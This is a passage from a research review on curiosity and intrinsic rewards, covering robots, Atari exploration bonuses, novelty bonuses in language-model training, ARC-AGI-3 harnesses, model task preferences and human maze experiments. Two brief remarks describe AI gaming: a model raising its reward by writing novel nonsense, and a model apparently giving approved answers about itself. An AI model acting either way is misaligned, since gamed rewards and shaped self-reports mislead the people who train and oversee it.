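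Runs on the real robot took hours, so the researchers trained a computer model on recordings of the robot and its surroundings, then ran the program 200 times in the model. The agent reached a period of reliable biting in every run and a period of reliable hitting in 78 per cent of them. The complete sequence, with looking first and unaimed attempts before aimed ones, appeared in 34 per cent of runs. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this mixture of regularity and variation to infant development, in which children also differ in the order and timing of their skills.

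However, the order probably resulted largely from the designers' choices. Looking has two adjustable settings, biting has three and hitting has four, so the movements increased in difficulty in that order. The experiment on the mat also did not include a robot with a different intrinsic reward. A robot that sought novelty might have gone through similar stages.

The same researchers did compare rewards in a simpler simulation, where a wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that reacted to its sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, and another made it jump to the robot. A third made it stop, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot turned its wheels. The robot seeking learning progress first concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict. After mastering that, it moved on to making the toy stop. It rarely chose the sounds that made the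 toy move at random.

The robot rewarded for learning progress learned to predict the distance to the stopped toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. A robot that chose the actions with the largest expected errors also learned more slowly than the progress-driven robot, because it spent time where there was nothing to learn. Schmidhuber's 1991 test of learning progress did not include a comparison with a reward for errors. The result favours learning progress, but the designers had made a large share of the sounds in the room useless.

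Oudeyer and colleagues also report a simulation by Moulin-Frier and colleagues in which a learner controlled a realistic model of the human vocal tract. It could experiment by itself or imitate a simulated caretaker's sounds, and it chose between them according to the progress each had brought. It first learned to produce a voice, then varied unarticulated sounds, and then produced simple syllables. It rarely imitated at the start because the caretaker's sounds were too difficult for it to make progress. Human infants also begin with vocal play and are later influenced more by the speech around them. The simulation shows that choosing by progress can produce this shift without a preset timetable, though other rules that start with easy sounds might do the same.

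### Montezuma's Revenge

Robot researchers build the environments in which they test their robots, but Atari video games offered a test that was not designed with curiosity in mind. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick movements and receives the game's score as its extrinsic reward. The usual baseline is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes the action it currently rates highest most of the time and a random action the rest of the time.

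*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) added a bonus for prediction error to a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and tested it on 14 games. The agents learned significantly faster than with ε-greedy exploration, and often kept improving after the ε-greedy agents had levelled off. In one game, the agent's model predicted the effects of resurfacing badly, so the bonus led the agent to resurface, and it eventually learned to do so at the right time. But in Q\*bert the bonus lowered the score, because the game changed dramatically and the predictor could not adapt quickly. Almost every state then earned the same bonus, so the bonus could not guide the agent.

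*Montezuma's Revenge* became the main test game. The player searches rooms full of traps for keys that open doors, and the first level has 24 rooms. The rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, so random moves almost never reach one. Most published agents scored close to zero.

Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-count bonus on five games where ε-greedy exploration is inefficient, and it made the largest difference in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained with the bonus reliably found its way through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. In one run it consistently reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, the highest score reported for an agent at that time.

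The researchers also changed how the agent learned from rewards. Ordinary Q-learning updates each estimate from the next one, so a distant reward affects earlier estimates slowly, one step at a time. The researchers mixed this update with the *Monte Carlo return*, the total reward that actually followed, so a single success can raise the value of moves made hundreds of steps earlier. This improved results both with and without the bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, reports that the later work on neural density models also found that the mixed update helps exploration in games with rare rewards. Some of the improvement over earlier agents therefore came from learning faster from success, but the bonus also contributed, since the comparison with and without it used the same update.

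Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to A3C, a different learning algorithm, and ran it on 60 games. A3C failed to score at least 50 per cent better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 games with it. The bonus raised the median score only slightly but improved the results significantly in at least a quarter of the games. One would expect such a modest gain, because ε-greedy exploration is good enough for many of the games.

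Burda and colleagues used random network distillation to train agents on Montezuma's Revenge. Most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames from 128 copies of the game running in parallel, more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level. To their knowledge, it was the first to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The novelty bonus rose when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and was very high the first time it picked up a torch.

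### Playing without the score

Agents that never receive the game score give clearer evidence of what a bonus does on its own. Burda and colleagues trained some agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation as their only reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700. Bellemare's best run, which used both the score and a bonus as rewards, scored about the same with about one-twentieth as many frames.

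The score rose at first because the agent had to pick up keys to see new rooms. It later fell because repeatedly picking up the same key soon stopped earning a bonus, so the agent neglected a scoring skill it had mastered. Adding the score as a reward keeps the agent using such skills.

The agents explored more when their decisions took into account the novelty they might find in later games. They also found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, because the higher value gave more weight to discoveries far in the future. When Burda and colleagues added the game score as a reward, a higher discount factor for the score improved performance, but a higher one for the novelty bonus hurt exploration. So settings that suit an agent driven only by curiosity may not suit one that also has a task.

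"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" trained agents on 54 games and simulated tasks without using the score as a reward. The agents were rewarded only for errors in predicting the next state's features, yet their scores rose in many games. Game designers tend to place points along the way to new scenes, so an agent that looks for new scenes also collects points. This makes video games a more favourable test for curiosity than most jobs, where the next useful step is often something the worker has done many times before. In *Pong*, two curious agents learned to keep the ball in play for very long rallies, even though a player scores only when the opponent misses.

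The researchers also tested the noisy-TV problem by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents still received a reward for reaching the goal, but they learned to reach it far more slowly with the television present. In some runs they eventually learned to reach it reliably. The delay affected both agents with random features and those with features from Pathak's curiosity module.

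### How much the bonus contributed

Most of these reports compare whole agents, which differ in their learning algorithm and amount of training as well as in their bonus. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, isolated the effect of the bonus by testing several bonuses with the same learner, Rainbow, which was then the leading algorithm for learning action values. Marc Bellemare, whose group had introduced pseudo-counts, was a co-author.

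When all were tested with the same learner, the more recent bonuses did not significantly improve performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* or across the seven Atari games considered hard to explore. On easier games, the bonuses could lower the score, sometimes below that of ε-greedy exploration. Where points are easy to find, a bonus gives the agent a second goal that competes with scoring.

The findings of Taïga and colleagues undermine the idea that each new record on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from a better way of exploring. Details of the other studies support this conclusion. The mixed update helped Bellemare's agents even without a bonus, and Burda and colleagues found that scores improved when more copies of the game ran in parallel.

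The result may be specific to Rainbow, and a bonus may help other learners more. Bellemare's results with A3C are consistent with this, because A3C tends to explore poorly by itself and the bonus helped it in a good number of games. The agents that found more than half the rooms without seeing the score show that a bonus can direct behaviour over long distances. So bonuses work where rewards are rare, but there is little evidence from this period that the newer ones worked better than the older ones, or that adding one is a good idea in general.

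Later systems raised the scores much further, but they make it even harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the novelty bonus. Never Give Up, which DeepMind published in 2020, combined random network distillation with a second novelty bonus that resets with each game, so the agent is still rewarded for entering rooms it saw in earlier games and may need to cross again. It averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents had scored nothing without demonstrations or hand-made features. Agent57, published the same year, added a controller that adjusts how much the agent explores and how far ahead it looks. It was the first program to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. This shows that a system with novelty bonuses can handle both easy and hard games, but much of that breadth may come from the adaptive controller.

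Go-Explore, from Uber's AI laboratory, used no intrinsic reward. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, returned to one of them and explored from there with random actions. It preferred places it had rarely chosen before, so counts still guided the search without being part of a reward. The 2019 version averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without special knowledge of the game. The early version returned to a place by restoring a saved game state, which a robot cannot do in a real room. Still, its results suggest that part of the difficulty had been getting back to the edge of known territory, and a fading novelty reward does little to help with that.

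Outside Atari, researchers have used bonuses on tasks where the agent sets continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint. Saglam and Kozat (2022), in *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, train a second network to push the agent towards states where its estimates of future reward are most wrong. On most of their simulated movement tasks, they report faster learning and higher final returns than with random disturbances. The agent should largely ignore surprises unrelated to reward, such as a television whose pictures don't affect the score. But random rewards, such as a slot machine's payouts, would still produce errors and could attract the agent.

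### Noise and danger in recent simulations

Since Agent57, the standard Atari scores no longer show whether a program can reach human level at exploring. Gruaz and colleagues' 2025 comparisons use much smaller worlds, but they isolate the effect of each reward better than a high score does. Over 10,000 steps in the mixed mazes, agents seeking surprise ended up spending much of their time in the random room, while agents seeking novelty spread their time almost evenly.

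The random room in these mazes has only 16 states, so its noise is much milder for a novelty-seeking agent than that of a screen that never repeats a picture. Resistance to noise in such a small world may therefore not carry over to agents that learn from images.

None of the mazes is dangerous, since an agent can always leave the sink. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) studies agents that must balance knowledge against control while still building a model of their world. The world has slippery ice, where the agent cannot control where it ends up, so its empowerment is low. An agent that seeks information has a reason to step onto the ice because the outcome is uncertain, but losing control in a dangerous place could be fatal.

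Agents that sought only empowerment stayed in the corner where they started because they already had enough control there. This matches the failure of naive empowerment in Gruaz's mazes. Agents that sought both empowerment and information gain explored more than agents with empowerment alone, and more safely than agents with information gain alone. Exploration also improved the agent's model, which revealed new ways to control its surroundings and so gave it an incentive to go further.

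Both 2025 studies therefore favour combining information gain with another reward, novelty in one and empowerment in the other. A novelty reward keeps an agent from neglecting parts of a world that may change, while an empowerment reward keeps it away from places it cannot control. Neither study tests all three together. The ice world is also very simple, and its designers leave more naturalistic environments and a comparison with people on the same tasks for future work.

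### From a working agent to an animal

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behavior. The robot on the play mat went from looking to aimed biting without food, praise or a built-in timetable, so a theory of development does not need any of these to explain such a sequence. A simulation can also show that a mechanism is useful, as when agents seeking novelty and information found a hidden reward sooner. These results make it possible to explain curiosity in animals as a product of natural selection, but any other mechanism that works equally well could be explained the same way.

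The formulas are often hard to tell apart because their rewards tend to rise and fall together. Gruaz and colleagues let an agent wander at random through the mixed mazes and calculated all six rewards at every step. While the agent's model was still developing, surprise, information gain and the maximum occupancy reward correlated with one another at 0.87 or higher. Novelty and the bottleneck reward correlated at about 0.7. A brain signal that tracked surprise during such a task would probably track information gain almost as well. To separate them, an experimenter would need to look at moments when the formulas give different rewards, such as when an outcome is random and the animal already knows that it is.

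Long-term behaviour distinguishes these drives better. Once the agents knew the mixed maze completely, those seeking surprise stayed mostly in the random room and those seeking empowerment mostly in the source room, which has the most options. An experimenter could put people or animals in such a maze and see where they end up. Interpreting the result would still require assuming that the subjects plan as well as the simulated agents do.

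There may also be no single right formula. Gruaz and colleagues list human experiments that support novelty, surprise, information gain, the rate of progress and empowerment. They suggest that the results may differ because the best strategy depends on the task. If so, a good fit in one task is weak evidence of what drives the same person in another.

*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) raises a more basic objection, that intrinsic rewards produce behaviour conceptually unlike curiosity. These rewards usually go to an agent for being in a situation with good potential for learning, so the agent tries to get back to that situation. A person who hears a riddle wants the answer, which may be somewhere else, rather than to hear the riddle again. The paper presents a prototype agent that separates situations that arouse curiosity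 from situations that satisfy it.

The objection applies best to specific exploration, as in Berlyne's experiment with blurred pictures. An agent with a count bonus would have no reason to prefer the matching sharp picture to any other unseen picture. Such an agent is a better model of diversive exploration. An agent seeking information gain could in principle handle the riddle too, if its model linked the answer to the question and it planned far enough ahead to find it. The agents in the Atari experiments had no such model of what they did not know.

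## Exploration by language-model agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and samples one. Developers first train the model to predict a large amount of text, and many then apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In this reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the extrinsic reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

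A game-playing agent that starts with no prior knowledge may never reach its first reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A language model has already learned from a large amount of text, so it usually starts out getting some answers right. Its difficulty comes later, when its attempts at a problem become more and more alike.

### How rewarding correct answers narrows the search

GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to the same question. For each answer, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

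Suppose the model solves a problem by method A in 30 per cent of its attempts and by method B in 10 per cent, and fails in the rest. Both methods earn the same reward. A group of eight answers has a 43 per cent chance of containing no example of B, in which case the group does not reinforce B. Averaged over many groups, A gets three times as much reinforcement as B because it appears three times as often, so the model comes to favour A.

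Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this narrowing with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle small enough for a program to list every solution. A typical puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9, using each once. They trained one model with PPO, an older algorithm that also learns to estimate the expected reward, and examined a public series of models trained with GRPO. The two runs used different sets of puzzles, so figures can be compared only within a run.

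| Run and training step | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The later models do much better than the earlier ones when given one attempt, but worse when given hundreds. Zhou and Li traced this loss to how the models open their solutions, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening is the chance that the model starts that way multiplied by the chance that it finishes correctly from there. For openings it rarely chose, the late PPO model reached a correct solution 1.8 per cent of the time when left to itself and 21.2 per cent of the time when the researchers supplied the opening.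 The earlier model reached one 11.3 per cent of the time when given the opening. The late model had therefore become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

More randomness doesn't fix this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its output was as varied as it had been before reinforcement learning. Over many attempts, the trained model did slightly better than it had with less randomness, but still worse than the original model.

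Researchers disagree about whether the training ever teaches a model to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that it does, but that training for too long then hides the gain. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, the share of puzzles solved within 256 attempts rose from 22.8 per cent before training to 59.6 per cent at step 50, which seems to support this view. However, the untrained model put fewer than 3 per cent of its answers in a valid format, so some of that rise probably came from learning the answer format.

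### Three signals of novelty in text

An intrinsic bonus can counter the narrowing by rewarding method B more than method A while B is rare. The designer must decide what makes an answer rare. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first turned each answer into a numerical summary, sorted the summaries into cells and counted how many fell into each. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished them.

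They then used the model's own probabilities. If *q* is the question, o_1 to o_T are the tokens of the answer and π is the model's policy, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t | q, o_1 … o_{t−1})

This is the average surprise of the answer under the model that wrote it. The full reward is

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness, ω is the weight of the bonus, α sets its scale, and κ limits it to a fraction of r, so that strange wording can't make up for a wrong answer.

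Their second signal comes from the critic, the part of a PPO system that estimates the expected reward from the text so far. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, each trained on a different random share of the data, and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. Three estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a bonus of 0.24, while 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 give less than 0.01. The estimates should be close for the kinds of answer the model has tried often. Under simplifying assumptions, the bonus is equivalent to one based on pseudo-counts, and in the experiments it shrank as training went on.

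Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used the distance between internal representations. As a language model reads or writes a token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They averaged these over an answer to get one vector h_i for each answer in a group, and gave answer *i* the bonus

h_iᵀ (λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ)⁻¹ h_i

The sum covers all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose three of four answers have the same vector, of length 1, and the fourth answer's vector is perpendicular to it. If λ is close to zero, the first three answers each get a bonus of about ⅓ and the fourth gets about 1. The formula therefore acts like a 1/N count bonus, except that it counts similar answers instead of identical ones.

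| Signal | Model and baseline | Measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely wording | Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | Average score on four maths benchmarks | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Disagreement among 16 value estimates | Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO | Average score on four maths benchmarks | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| Distance between hidden states | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | Attempts per problem for the same success rate on AIME 2024 | 256 | 80 |

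The gains in the first two rows are modest, and two of the four benchmarks are editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with only 30 questions each. The gains also depended heavily on how the bonus was weighted during training. When Dai and colleagues kept the weight for unlikely wording constant, the average was 48.2 per cent, the same as with no bonus. It reached 50.6 per cent only when they kept the weight high early on and then cut it abruptly. The programmer schedules this decline, which happens automatically in a count bonus as things become familiar.

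Tuyls and colleagues use a bonus that rewards variety within a batch of answers. They recompute it from scratch for each batch and compare an answer only with the others in that batch, so the bonus does not depend on how often the model has given the answer before. Even an answer the model has written a thousand times receives a high bonus if it differs from the rest of its batch.

### New ideas or new phrasing

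A bonus for unlikely wording can't distinguish a new proof from an old proof in odd words. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy and how well the model's confidence matched its correctness, but not whether the model used more methods. Disagreement between value estimates is a more promising signal, because the estimates predict whether an answer will be correct. But the critic's estimates are based on the same text, so unusual phrasing may also make them disagree.

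Tuyls and colleagues found that their trained model's answers were less likely under the original model than GRPO's answers were. They take this as a sign of new behaviour, but it could equally reflect new phrasing. Their better evidence is that the model solved more problems when given many attempts, which rewording alone would not achieve. They also used the bonus without any training to pick a varied set of answers from a large pool. With this method, strong models usually needed fewer checks to find a correct answer, while weak models gained nothing or did worse. The method lost its advantage when they generated the pool with very random sampling, probably because incoherent text also has unusual hidden states.

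In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) applied random network distillation to a language model's hidden states and added the predictor's error as a novelty bonus to the reward of DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Only correct answers could earn the bonus, because otherwise the model could increase its reward by writing novel nonsense. With this restriction, the bonus seems to have produced mostly new phrasing in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The model used a wider vocabulary, but its average score on five maths benchmarks fell from 45.6 to 45.1 per cent. It also did worse on tests of general ability than before the training.

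To address this, they used one model to explore and trained another for final use. The *explorer* trains with the novelty bonus. They then discard its wrong, overlong and repetitive answers and keep the shortest one left for each problem, up to 500 in a round. A *student* model learns to imitate these answers and then trains on correctness alone. The next round starts from that student. With the same computing budget for reinforcement learning, the final student scored 51.8 per cent, while DAPO alone reached only 47.3 per cent even with four times as many training steps. With 64 attempts per problem, the student solved 83.0 per cent, against 74.6 per cent for DAPO.

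Over the rounds, the student's reasoning approached the explorers' in variety, while its vocabulary became less varied. Punjwani and Goldblum conclude that varied wording is not a useful target for exploration. When they replaced random network distillation with either of two other novelty bonuses, one adapted from Tuyls and colleagues, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and stayed above DAPO's. The choice of bonus therefore mattered less than the filtering and the separate student. Taïga and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Atari agents.

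A more direct approach defines rarity by method. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) clusters attempts at a problem by overall strategy, checks correctness separately, and treats attempts in small clusters as more unusual. Models trained this way covered more of the solution strategies that human annotators had identified. Whatever does the clustering still has to recognise when two differently worded answers share an idea.

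Some agents may not need an exploration bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent that searches for documents, rewarding only correct final answers. After training, the agent could solve five new problems but could no longer solve one it had solved before. A version with an exploration bonus gained less, though a hardware conflict cut its training short. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left little for a bonus to add.

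### Choosing what to practise

In all these experiments the researchers choose the problems, but an agent can also choose its own. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that selects goals phrased in ordinary language by the learning progress it predicts for each.

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress, measured as the recent rise in its chance of success, spends little time on goals it always or never reaches. Oudeyer's robot followed the same principle but had only a few kinds of movement to compare. An agent with a very large set of goals can't try each one often enough to measure its progress directly. Earlier methods either scaled poorly or relied on experts to sort the goals into categories.

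MAGELLAN instead uses the language model inside the agent to learn how goals relate to one another. An agent that has begun to succeed at growing carrots could predict its progress at growing potatoes before trying. By using these predictions to choose what to practise next, the agent mastered every goal in a large set, though its designers still define the goals it can choose from. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) changes the reward itself, combining the hidden-state bonus of Tuyls and colleagues with a "usefulness" bonus based on Schmidhuber's theory of compression.

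### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based puzzle games without instructions to test how well a model explores. A player has to try actions, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had set the highest scores to date.

The score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set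 to "high" in both, the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 per cent.

The model is the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from a stronger drive to explore. An agent that loses track of what it has tried can't tell a new action from an old one, and its exploration will look aimless whatever its motive. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and long conversations were condensed.

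Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements and used them to plan. This is very good exploration for a planner that aims only to maximize its score, and the test is designed to reward it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the games reward exploring efficiently and setting one's own goals when the objective is unclear. The simulated rat that sought only food also explored, opening the unknown door when enough runs remained. A player that also sought novelty might well do worse than Astra, because it would keep trying things after it had understood the game. Some of people's extra actions could come from such curiosity, but they could equally come from slower learning.

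The games also don't test for the noisy-TV problem. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's caution that the games are closed, deterministic puzzles, which do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Because they are deterministic, they have no source of endless randomness on which a model could waste its time.

A *bandit task*, a repeated choice between simulated slot machines with unknown payoffs, could separate the motives better, as the last run did for the simulated rats. The experimenter tells the model how many pulls remain and makes an untried machine slightly worse on average than a familiar one. A model that still reliably chooses the untried machine on the last pull either values something besides points or learned the habit elsewhere. Comparing the model with people would require giving both the same information and the same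 number of pulls, because a higher total score alone could reflect better arithmetic or memory.

Even a model that passed this test might not have an intrinsic reward. The bonuses described above exist only during training, and when someone later uses the model, only the tendency produced by training remains. Punjwani and Goldblum's student reasoned in more varied ways than a model trained with DAPO alone, even though it never received a reward for novelty. A model could also learn to try untested options by imitating curious people in its training text.

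### Task choice and claims of boredom

Some developers now study whether their models have preferences. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a section on task preferences, as did its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the later study, according to the independent summary *Task Preferences*, Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model would choose it. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested, and it was the first to favour tasks that gave it more scope to act and explore by itself.

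A model's choice of difficult work over easy, closely supervised work doesn't show whether it would tire of a task, though a person might make the same choice from boredom. The comparison varies the task, not how many times the model has just done it. The preference could also come from training that rewards success on difficult problems. The system card for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published with the model, also has a section on distress after failing at a task, but failure is a different trigger from monotony.

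A language model that has reformatted two hundred address lists might write that it is bored. People who find such work tedious wrote much of the text it learned from, so the complaint could be a likely continuation of the conversation even if no internal signal pushes the model away from the task. A denial of boredom is no more reliable, because developers also shape how models describe themselves. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have learned to give approved answers when asked about itself.

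Such answers also change with what a model has just read. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz discusses that model's estimate of the chance that its own interests matter morally. The estimate fell from 41 per cent to between 15 and 35 per cent after the model had access to a draft of its system card and extensive internal documents. Whether a task is dull is a less abstract question, but a report of boredom could be just as sensitive to context.

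A self-report is stronger evidence if it agrees with other measurements. *Section 5*, another summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, notes that the model's answers were less formulaic than those of earlier models and harder to influence, and that its stated preferences correlated with internal representations of emotion. These findings make it less likely that the stated preferences are only words. They don't show what the representations are for, since a model also needs some representation of boredom to write convincingly about a bored character.

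A model's decision to stop working has practical consequences, unlike a remark about boredom, but it too can have many causes. The model may judge the job finished, make more errors as the conversation grows longer, or follow a trained habit of not wasting the user's time. To isolate boredom, an experimenter could compare conversations of equal length, one repeating the same task and one with varied tasks, and offer the model a way out at the same points in both. If the model left the repeated task more often, however the offer was worded and even when leaving lowered its score, that would be good evidence of a signal that works like boredom, though it would not show that the model felt anything.

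The experimenter should also vary where the exit leads. If the model leaves for another task that is already familiar and no more rewarding, novelty-seeking can't explain the move, just as it can't explain why the rat went to the familiar room D.

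## Experiments with adults

With adults, unlike rats, an experimenter can explain exactly what a task pays, check afterwards what they understood of it, and ask how bored they were. But adults also bring years of experience to the laboratory, so their apparent taste for novelty may be a habit that has been useful elsewhere.

### A maze with fifty useless pictures

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are prone to the noisy-TV problem, which was first raised about artificial agents and which many researchers assumed did not affect people. Participants explored a maze of 61 pictures, or states. Each picture appeared on a screen above three grey disks, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. Three pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and six formed a path to the goals.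 At each step of the path, one disk led forward and another led to one of two trap pictures, from which the participant had to start the path again. At the fourth picture, the remaining disk led into a region of 50 other pictures, none of them a goal. There, two of the disks always brought up another of the 50 pictures at random, and the third led back to the path.

The participants knew what the three goal pictures looked like and what each was worth, and they had to find any goal five times. They did not know how many pictures there were or whether any of the disks worked at random. The researchers set the odds so that everyone who completed the path would almost certainly reach the same goal every time. They randomly assigned the value of that goal for each participant. After exclusions, 21 people had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3 and 17 had one worth 4.

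Once they had found this goal, the three groups had different financial incentives to keep looking. Someone with the 2-franc goal could hope to earn 2 francs more on each of the four remaining searches, or 8 francs in total, while someone with the 4-franc goal already had the best one and could not earn more by looking further.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps, but they spent more time in the random region in the second half than in the first. In the later searches, people who had found a lower-value goal took longer to return to it and spent a larger share of their time among the random pictures. Even so, some people in the 4-franc group kept visiting the random region.

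The 2-franc group had a good reason to search at first, since the better goals had to be somewhere. But the most they could gain from finding one shrank from 8 francs to 2 by the last search, and every fruitless visit made it less likely that the region contained a goal. A value-of-information account therefore predicts that their searches would get shorter. The researchers found no sign of this, but the evidence for a constant search length is only moderate. The data were 3.7 times as probable if there was no trend as if there was one.

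People might also have stayed in the region because they were lost. To check, the researchers had participants finish by drawing the connections between the pictures. Each link on the path was drawn correctly by at least 75 per cent of them, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path, so most people knew most or all of the way back to the money.

The researchers next asked which intrinsic reward would make a simulated agent behave like the participants. Each simulated agent kept two sets of estimates, one of future extrinsic reward and one of future intrinsic reward, and chose action *a* in state *s* with a probability proportional to

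exp[β_ext Q_ext(s, a) + β_int Q_int(s, a)]

The weights β_ext and β_int set how much each kind of reward counts and how random the choices are. Three versions of the agent sought novelty, information gain or surprise. A fourth had no intrinsic reward but began with optimistic estimates of the reward from untried actions. The researchers fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty-seeking version best explained most participants' choices in all three groups, and the information-gain version came second. The novelty-seeking version also matched the participants most closely on 43 summary statistics. It correctly predicted more than 40 per cent of individual clicks in the first search and more than 60 per cent in the last, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

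This is the best evidence so far that people have a noisy-TV problem, but it has limits. The versions with an intrinsic reward each had 27 adjustable parameters, and the weights could differ between the three groups. The model can therefore fit the finding that people with a poorer goal explored more, but it doesn't explain it. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models as tools for summarising data, and decline to claim that the winning one reflects how people think. The simulated agents also learned about each picture separately, whereas people generalised. Half of the participants who drew a link between the path and one particular random picture had never made that transition themselves. Someone who can work out that a whole class of disks is random might lose interest for reasons that none of these models can represent.

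Exploring also cost no money, though it took time. A participant with the 4-franc goal who found the pictures more amusing than the path could look at them without losing money, so the experiment does not show how much people would pay for novelty. The researchers deliberately left out a charge for each click because it would have complicated the comparison with artificial agents. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort did not change how curious people were. But someone can stay just as curious and still decide that finding out isn't worth the effort, so it would be useful to repeat the maze experiment with a charge for each click.

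The researchers removed four people who took more than three times their group's average time in the later searches, assuming they weren't paying attention. But these people may have been the keenest explorers, in which case removing them made the attraction to the random region look weaker than it was.

### Other tasks, other winners

Experiments in which people choose between activities and can see how well they are doing tend to favour learning progress. In Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, 55 students guessed where cartoon characters would come out from behind a hedge. They could switch between three characters at any time, and good guesses earned them nothing. One character came out at widely scattered places around a fairly stable spot. Another came out close to a spot that often moved,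 and the third was in between on both counts.

The researchers used a model of an ideal learner to estimate the likely error of each guess, and calculated learning progress as the fall in this error from one guess to the next. When progress was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, people were about 12 per cent less likely to leave the character they were playing with. The character's familiarity did not clearly affect whether they left. But novelty mattered most when people chose which character to play with next. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, while the same increase in expected progress multiplied them by 1.3.

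This result bears on whether avoiding boredom is the same as seeking novelty. If one quantity governs when people leave and another governs where they go, a single novelty bonus can't describe both decisions. The result is only suggestive, because the effect of progress on leaving was small and a person who left had only two characters to choose from.

By contrast, in an earlier study that Poli and colleagues describe, people chose freely among 64 games, and their reported progress did not predict their choices. They preferred new games and moved from easier to harder ones. People may be poor judges of their own progress, which would explain why a calculated measure works better than a reported one. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, also calculated progress from performance. They let people choose among several tasks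 of different difficulty, one of which had nothing to learn. The models that best fitted people's choices included both learning progress and how often they were right.

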